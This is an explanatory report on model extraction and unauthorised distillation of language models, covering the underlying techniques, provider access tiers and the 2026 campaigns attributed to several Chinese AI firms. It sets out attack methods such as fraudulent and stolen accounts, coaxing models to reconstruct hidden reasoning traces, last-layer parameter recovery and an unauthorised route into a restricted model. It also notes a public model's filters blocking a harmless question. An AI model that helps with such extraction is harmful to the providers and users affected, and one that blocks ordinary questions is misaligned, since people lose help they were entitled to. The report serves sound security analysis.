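# Defences Against Model Extraction and Unauthorised Distillation

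## What model extraction and distillation are

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually the stronger of the two. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The method also works on somebody else's model. Companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface through which programs send requests and receive answers, and a customer can keep the answers and train a model on them.

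Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher's owner forbids. Companies and officials also use the terms "adversarial distillation" and "distillation attacks", but they don't all mean the same thing by them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* includes any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs to help train or improve another. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the term for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, covers only extraction for a foreign adversary, which would exclude an American start-up that secretly distilled an American rival's model. The owner's prohibition is the simplest test, and it covers all these cases.

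Model extraction is an older and broader term from computer security. It means reproducing a model's behaviour, or recovering some of its parameters (the numbers set during training), by querying the model rather than breaking in to copy its files. In February 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models, and in September US security agencies named six Chinese companies, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported.

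### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Users normally see only the chosen token. The probabilities carry much more information, and distillation began as a way to use them.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google and wanted to replace models that were too cumbersome to serve to many users. Their central observation was that the relative probabilities a model gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. For example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns this information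 along with the right answers.

They tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probability of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

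Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Write q(k) for the teacher's probability of word k and p(k) for the student's. The loss for one word is then

L(probabilities) = −Σₖ q(k) · log p(k)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a longer passage, the losses at each position add up. The total is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An outsider who receives only text does not know q and needs a loss that does without it. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, supplied one while working on machine translation. They did have the teacher's probabilities and wanted the student to match them over whole sentences, but the number of possible sentences is far too large to sum over. Their shortcut was to treat the teacher's finished sentence y, written in reply to the input x, as if it were the correct answer:

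L(text) = −log p(y | x) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

This is the standard loss for training on human-written text, applied to text the teacher generated. It requires no special software and no knowledge of the teacher's internals.

To see the difference, suppose the prompt is "The cat slept on the" and the only possible next words are "mat", "rug" and "moon".

| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the full probabilities | Push from the text "mat" |
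|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| rug | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The push for each word is the target minus the student's current probability, and its sign shows whether a training step raises or lowers the student's raw score for that word. Training on the full probabilities raises the score for "rug" slightly and lowers the score for "moon" a lot, while training on the single word "mat" lowers both. The loss on the probabilities starts at 0.95 and can fall only to 0.75, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The loss on the text starts at 0.69 and reaches zero only if the student becomes certain of "mat", which would make it more confident than the teacher.

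An attacker can make up for the missing information by repeating the prompt. If they send it a hundred times and the teacher samples its replies, about 70 will be "mat", 25 "rug" and 5 "moon", and the average push will be close to the push from the full probabilities. The attacker has to pay for a hundred requests this way, whereas one would be enough if the teacher returned its full probabilities.

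Owners have a further advantage, because they can adjust the probabilities before the student sees them. Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities:

q(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σᵢ exp(z(i)/T)

At temperature T = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the less likely words have more influence on the student's training.

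In translation experiments, training a student on the teacher's text worked at least about as well as training it on word probabilities. For each source sentence, Kim and Rush kept one high-scoring sentence from the teacher, although it typically held only one or two per cent of the teacher's total probability. Students trained on these sentences did better than those trained on word probabilities from English to German, and about as well on Thai and English. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, still treats the two methods as the main ones of their kind. Today's chatbots are usually distilled from text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal procedure as collecting prompts, letting the teacher answer them, and training the student on the pairs. It adds that many providers have restricted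 access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction.

### Kinds of extraction

Four activities often go by the name of "stealing a model", and they call for different defences.

Copying behaviour is the broadest form of model extraction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe an attacker with a limited number of queries who sends the target a wide range of prompts, records the answers, and trains a substitute to give similar ones. The substitute behaves much like the original, though its size and design may differ.

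Distilling a chosen skill uses the same procedure with narrower prompts. An attacker who wants a better programming model asks only programming questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists the usual targets in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, the handling of images, and general reasoning. Security researchers distinguish "accuracy", where the copy performs as well as the target on some kind of task, from "fidelity", where it gives the same output as the target on every input. A competitor who wants a product needs accuracy only on the tasks its customers care about, so it can succeed without coming close to a full copy.

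An attacker can try to recover a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, by querying the model and working backwards from its answers. This is feasible for small, simple models. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, though an attacker can recover parts.

A model's weights are its learned parameters, stored on the owner's servers, and a thief who copies the weight files has the model itself. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, leaves this kind of theft to conventional cybersecurity. This report instead covers the three activities that work through queries and answers.

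AI companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, with secure servers and programmes against disloyal insiders. CNAS points out that distillation bypasses these protections because it doesn't require access to the weights. The distiller needs only the model's answers, which the company sells. In the campaign that OpenAI disrupted, the operators manipulated their exchanges with the model. They broke no encryption, compromised no database and had no direct access to stored conversations.

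### A short history

The modern study of extraction began with models much simpler than chatbots. By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others hosted services that trained a model on a customer's data and let users query it, sometimes for a fee. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that users could reconstruct a model from its answers. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the sum into a confidence between 0 and 1. The conversion uses a known, reversible formula, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are normally enough to solve for all of them.

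The team trained models in their own accounts on Amazon and another service, BigML, then attacked them as an outsider would. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries. Two decision trees on BigML, which had to be extracted by searching rather than by solving equations, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. When the models used the obvious defence of returning only the predicted category and hiding the confidence, the team still built copies that matched on more than 99 per cent of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

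Seven years later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* (2023) that text alone could cheaply transfer the manner of a commercial chatbot. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA 7B, a small language model from Meta, on the results in three hours for less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

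That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges were five of Alpaca's developers and the test consisted of single instructions, such as drafting an email. The team found that Alpaca made up facts more readily than its teacher did; for example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Alpaca had matched the teacher on everyday requests, which is accuracy in the narrow sense, and it owed part of its ability to Meta's model. The team gave OpenAI's ban on customers developing competing models as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research.

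*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) extended parameter recovery to commercial language models. The attack targets the last layer, where the model turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is far larger than h (some models have 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096), so every list of scores is a mixture of the same h underlying patterns. An attacker who collects more than h such lists can find h by counting the independent patterns. The attacker can then compute the last layer, up to a change of coordinates that no number of queries can determine.

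No commercial API returned the complete scores, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token they named. The team used this control to uncover the hidden scores a few at a time. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the value of h for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They had warned the companies in advance, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

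Nobody has since extended the attack to a model's deeper layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this to the limited information in the model's answers rather than to a technique researchers have yet to find. Parameter recovery therefore remains a limited threat to large models, and the practical danger is distillation.

### How outputs enter training

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pre-training, they train it to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, they first train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for solving problems (reinforcement learning). CNAS identifies four ways a stronger model's outputs can help in this process.

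**Synthetic examples** are the most familiar kind of distillation data. The developer prompts the teacher and trains the student on its replies, as the Alpaca group did. The teacher can also write the problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillers who wanted tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

**Reasoning traces** are the step-by-step text that many models write before a final answer. They show a student how to break a problem down, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls them especially valuable because they can contain information that the answer omits. Leading companies now hide them for this reason, and attackers try to get models to reveal them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, attackers can do this indirectly by submitting a draft chain of reasoning and asking the teacher to criticise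 and improve it.

**Data cleaning** puts the teacher to work as an editor. It removes duplicates, junk and subtle errors from material that the developer collected elsewhere.

In **grading**, the student model attempts a problem, the teacher model marks the attempt, and the mark becomes the student's reward. Simple arithmetic is easy to check, but some tasks need a very capable grader. CNAS gives the example of moving an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature intact, where only a very capable model can tell whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic found one company using Claude as a grader.

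Cleaning and grading do not fit the loss functions above, because the student may never train on text that the teacher wrote. The teacher's judgement decides which examples the student sees or which attempts earn a reward. That judgement can be as short as "keep" or "7 out of 10", so a defence that hides the reasoning or subtly rewords long answers has little to act on. Developers can also combine these uses. In a February 2026 letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning traces to pipelines that mix synthetic data, cleaning and reinforcement-style training.

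### Permission and the two kinds of user

Authorised and unauthorised distillation use the same technique, and Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish them by intent and legitimacy. Examples of permitted distillation are easy to find. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download. OpenAI sells tools that business customers use to make custom versions of its models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation techniques to build its open model Olmo 3. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) notes that an API cannot distinguish an individual distillation query from a legitimate one.

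Any defence therefore affects both cooperative and uncooperative users. Cooperative users identify themselves truthfully and keep to the terms of service, but they are still inconvenienced when the provider demands proof of identity, limits the number of requests or hides part of the answer. The Alpaca group was largely cooperative because it named its teacher model and published its training method, although its project fit poorly with OpenAI's terms.

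A non-cooperative attacker never applies for access in their own name. They may open accounts under false identities, rent access from a reseller, or buy existing answers. A reseller sells use of a model through accounts it controls, which hides the real customer. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A buyer of such logs sends the provider no requests, so the buyer has no account for the provider to close and no traffic for it to inspect.

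## Access tiers and the users they bind

An access tier is a level of service with its own rules about who may use a model and on what conditions. AI developers introduced tiers mainly to keep dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, away from people likely to misuse them. Tiers also limit who can collect a model's answers, so they affect distillation.

### Structured access

The reasoning behind access tiers predates ChatGPT. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should provide access to a model's abilities through an interface they control instead of publishing the model. Anyone can copy a published model and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can vet users, offer different levels of access to different kinds of user, monitor what they do, and withdraw an ability that turns out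 to be harmful.

Restricting how people use a model takes both use controls and reproduction controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, or apply them through procedures such as vetting. Reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version without the restrictions. Without reproduction controls, use controls achieve little, because a user who can copy the model can avoid them. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries each user can send, to prevent users from copying the model through queries.

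In a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues had discussed a similar arrangement called central access licensing, in which customers pay to use a system without seeing its technical details. They also warned that model extraction could undo this arrangement.

Structured access relies on giving people a tool without the information they would need to recreate it. With a language model the two are hard to separate, because each answer is both the service the customer pays for and a possible training example. A per-user quota works only if the developer can tell users apart, because someone with many accounts can exceed the limit meant for one user.

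### Anthropic's releases of 2026

Anthropic's most capable models of 2026 are an example of tiered access. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, but released it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

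A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra filters. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation, or building cutting-edge AI.

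The filters also caught harmless questions. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system handed the question to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. (Anthropic had first planned to weaken some answers secretly, and dropped the plan after protests.)

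By November Anthropic had reached version 5.2 of both models. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes, and the one for security teams also unlocks advanced abilities in some of the company's other models.

The public model, Fable 5.2, lacks little that the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, offers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable scored 74.6. It attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered the filters. The restricted tier therefore mainly protects capabilities in hacking and biology. Distillers have mostly wanted coding, reasoning and tool use, which any Fable customer can get.

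#### Regional limits and nationality

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. This restriction applies to all its models, including the public ones, and the Chinese distillers had to get around it.

The US government briefly imposed a much stricter limit. On June 12, three days after Fable's release, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's filters, and it thought the concern was a misunderstanding. The government later lifted the controls,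 and both models returned.

The order revealed how little AI companies know about their users, though it had nothing to do with distillation. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concluded that developers now had to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) described a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around leading AI systems. Providers that can't identify their foreign customers will also struggle to identify those who work for a rival laboratory.

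#### Stored prompts

Some business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic ended this for Mythos and Fable and now keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, including when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Nothing changed for users of its consumer apps, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

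Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. The company's stated reasons concern hacking, espionage and extortion, but distillation is also hard to detect from a single request. A request for a careful data analysis looks ordinary until it is seen alongside tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts.

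By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. When automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log records each time they do.

Many companies still found the rule hard to accept. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026). Techzine noted that Microsoft was selling the same model to customers at the time.

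In September Anthropic offered a compromise it had worked out with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the records in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software scans them for serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

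The compromise suits a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen its login details. It would do less against a customer secretly distilling the model, since that customer would receive the warnings. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the option to eligible organisations, and its real-time filters still check every request.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar programme for security work, with three levels of access. It compares how each level responds to a request for a working attack on a published flaw in a common web-programming tool. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to help detect the flaw instead. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the user asks to run the attack against a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted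 access declines and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

The table shows Anthropic's levels as of November 2026 and OpenAI's as of June.

| Level | Who can use it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public, where Anthropic offers service | General use, with filters on risky subjects |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science organisations | Advanced cybersecurity and biology research |
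| GPT-5.5 | The public | General use, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted individuals and organisations | Most defensive security work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger checks | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. As with Mythos, the higher access tier gives a distiller few general skills that the public model lacks.

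OpenAI may require applicants to describe their organisation, security work and planned use of the model, and it does not approve everyone. Individuals who use the most permissive models must protect their accounts with a phishing-resistant login method, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login system has this protection.

The terms also forbid members to resell their access, pass other people's requests through it, or build it into products for outside customers. A member who follows these rules keeps the model's answers inside one organisation, whereas a company that builds a public chatbot on an ordinary API account passes them to anyone who uses the chatbot. A dishonest member could still break the rules, and OpenAI would have to detect the violation.

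### Three ways around a tier

An access tier is a rule about whom to serve, and the provider can apply it only to the identity a customer presents. A non-cooperative attacker presents a false identity or none.

After uncovering three distillation campaigns in February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts. These routes are meant to help people with modest resources. Anthropic gave no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear, but the finding makes sense because a new start-up has little history for a provider to check. Stricter checks also affect honest students and founders, who have the least history to show.

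An attacker can also take over a real customer's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that resellers often use API keys (the codes that identify a customer's programs) stolen from legitimate companies. In a hacking case from the same report, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. Vetting doesn't help here because the customer whose key was stolen is genuine.

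Members of a private Discord group told Bloomberg that they had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it (Tech Brew, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location, with help from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Fortune (2026) added that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story in late April.

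Much of this account comes from the group itself. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. If the account is right, carefully choosing about 50 organisations did not keep the group out, because it got in through a supplier. People with that access could read the model's answers and easily save them.

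Renting access from a reseller is the commercial form of the same method.

**Buying answers** bypasses access tiers completely, since the buyer never contacts the provider. Anthropic found that the sellers include access resellers, which often record conversations with US models without telling their customers.

All three methods are more useful for distillation than for other misuse, because a distiller can keep the model's answers and go on training with them after the provider closes the account. Someone who uses a model to hack needs it for every attack, and loses it when the account is closed. Shevlane counted the power to withdraw access among the main advantages of hosting a model, but that power does not extend to answers the provider has already given.

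### How Fable and Mythos fared

Fable 5 had a distillation filter, a ban on sales to China and 30-day record retention for most customers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reported that US security agencies, in their September advisory, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had still extracted data from Fable 5 to train a model called Kimi-K3. Moonshot did this within about three months of Fable 5's release.

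Anthropic's report from the same month supports part of this. It mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model and states that the company had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so by elimination the model was Fable. These sources show that the conditions on the public tier did not prevent extraction, but they don't show how much more data Moonshot would have collected without those conditions.

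The lack of observed attempts against Mythos is the best evidence for restricted tiers, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic can report only what it detects, and the Discord group apparently used Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Bloomberg's report. Distillers also had little reason to target Mythos after June 9, when the same underlying model became available to the public as Fable. The two months before that are more informative because Mythos Preview was then much more capable than anything Anthropic sold openly, and the company still saw no distiller try to reach it.

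### What tiers still achieve

A restricted tier reduces the number of answers in circulation. By June 2026 about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview or had been promised it, while Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some of the 200 are very large and employ contractors, so many more people than organisations have access. Even so, resellers have far fewer accounts to rent or steal, and buyers of recorded conversations will find fewer for sale.

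Vetting also raises the price of a false identity. A distiller's cost for identities, per answer, is

cost per answer = cost of one account ÷ answers collected before the account closes

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each. If stricter checks had added a hypothetical $100 to the cost of each account, the attackers would have paid another $2.4 million, or 15 cents per exchange. That might stop a small group, but a large AI company could afford it. Closing accounts sooner also raises the cost per exchange. If each account had lasted for only 67 exchanges, the same $100 would have added about $1.50 per exchange.

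Impersonating a Glasswing member would be much harder than opening a false student account. Most members run infrastructure or maintain software that many others rely on, and an organisation like that is hard to fake. An attacker would probably find it easier to steal a member's credentials or recruit one of its contractors.

Tiers also improve the provider's records. If there is unusual activity on a vetted organisation's account, the provider knows whom to call and has a contract to enforce. Stored prompts let it look for patterns over weeks and across accounts. Anthropic's argument about biology also applies to distillation. It found that filters alone can't work because the same question may come from a drug developer or a weapons researcher, and concluded that a provider also needs stored data and information about the account and the institution behind it.

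Despite these benefits, tiers disadvantage the people they leave out. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, about a thousand times the number of members in its Mythos access tier at the time. Critics of structured access also object that it lets a few companies decide who gets powerful technology. Shevlane accepts that this is a problem and suggests governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Whoever sets them, a tier protects a model's answers largely by keeping its membership small, yet Anthropic wants to expand the Mythos tier because defenders need the model.

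## The extraction campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described how outsiders had been distilling their models. OpenAI had suspected this since early 2025. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft then investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's outputs without permission. The 2026 disclosures included enough detail about accounts, prompts and volumes to roughly estimate what the distillers gained.

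### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a February 12 memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which forward requests and so hide where they come from. OpenAI said the employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically. Distillation had grown more sophisticated even as OpenAI tried to stop users who broke its terms, according to Bloomberg's report on the memo (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI traced most of this activity to China and occasionally some to Russia. The memo also mentioned Chinese model providers and university laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

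Google published its findings the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini usually shows users a summary of its reasoning, and the attackers wanted the full trace. In one instruction, they told Gemini to reason in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the wide variety of tasks in the questions that the attackers hoped to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces, but it does not say how much the attackers collected.

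Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world but named none of them. It reported no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Its account suggests that the practice extends beyond China, which has since become the focus of the American debate.

### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

Anthropic's disclosure followed on February 23 and was the most detailed. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted, and Moonshot AI for a fifth. DeepSeek, the best known of the three Chinese companies, accounted for less than one per cent.

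DeepSeek's operation produced just over 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. In others, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which yields a usable reasoning trace even when the model's original reasoning is hidden. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, in forms that would get past censorship. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

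Coordination between its accounts exposed DeepSeek. The accounts sent traffic in identical patterns at synchronised times, and they shared payment methods. This looked like load balancing, or spreading work across many accounts so that it runs faster and no single account stands out. Anthropic then used metadata, the technical information sent with a request, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

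Moonshot generated over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision, the use of software tools, and the skills a model needs to operate a computer by itself. It used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Later in the campaign, Moonshot focused on trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

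MiniMax's campaign was the largest, at over 13 million exchanges. It focused on programming and coordinating several tools. Anthropic identified the company from metadata and signs in the technical infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A distiller with a stock of prompts and a system for sending them can switch to a new teacher model quickly, because the prompts work on any model. A defence that ships with a new model may therefore face a full-scale campaign on its first day.

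### How strong the attribution is

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. Besides metadata, it relied on IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and, in some cases, on information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the evidence, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic also has an interest in the attributions, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

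The disclosures have some independent support. OpenAI's memo describes similar behaviour by DeepSeek employees, and Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but she was much less certain about how much they gained from it (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

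The outputs of Chinese models provide weaker evidence of distillation. Some models have identified themselves as Claude, which can happen when a model trains on text that Claude wrote. Analysts have also compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions this work but treats its weight as uncertain. The web contains a lot of chatbot text, so a model could pick up another model's habits even if its developer never sent that model a request.

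A correct attribution can show that a company's staff collected the data, but not which released model, if any, the data improved.

### The accusation against Alibaba

In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. It said the operators targeted software engineering, long tasks and the reasoning a model needs to act on its own. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes Anthropic calling it the largest known distillation attack on the company. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to give CNBC more detail, so the public case against Alibaba is less detailed than the one against DeepSeek or Moonshot.

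Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, compared with roughly 670 in the campaigns disclosed in February. Anthropic had tightened its checks on new accounts in between. The increase doesn't prove that the checks failed, because the two sets of accounts may have been of different kinds, but there is no sign that the checks made false accounts less productive. If every account had lasted the full 45 days, each would have averaged about 26 requests a day, which a busy programmer could easily match.

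### How much data the distillers collected

Anthropic counted exchanges, but the amount of training data also depends on their length. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gave a widely quoted estimate in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He left out DeepSeek, whose share was too small to affect the total.

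CNAS compared this estimate with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates the fine-tuning data at 6.4 billion tokens, based on about 800,000 examples and an assumed 8,000 tokens per example. CNAS concluded that the extracted data, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude".

The table applies Lambert's rate to each company separately and adds Alibaba.

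| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 45 to 113 times |

CNAS's comparison is too strong. An equal three-way split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is about one order of magnitude. The real split was very unequal, and DeepSeek collected fewer tokens than its own R1 set contains, even under Epoch AI's later, lower estimate of 4 billion. Only Alibaba's campaign, which became public after CNAS published, might reach two orders of magnitude, and only at the top of the range.

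A single rate for all four companies is also crude. A programming session can run to many pages, but a grade may be a few words long, so DeepSeek's true total could be well below the range in the table. However, Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, so the companies may have collected more from Claude without being noticed, or from other American models.

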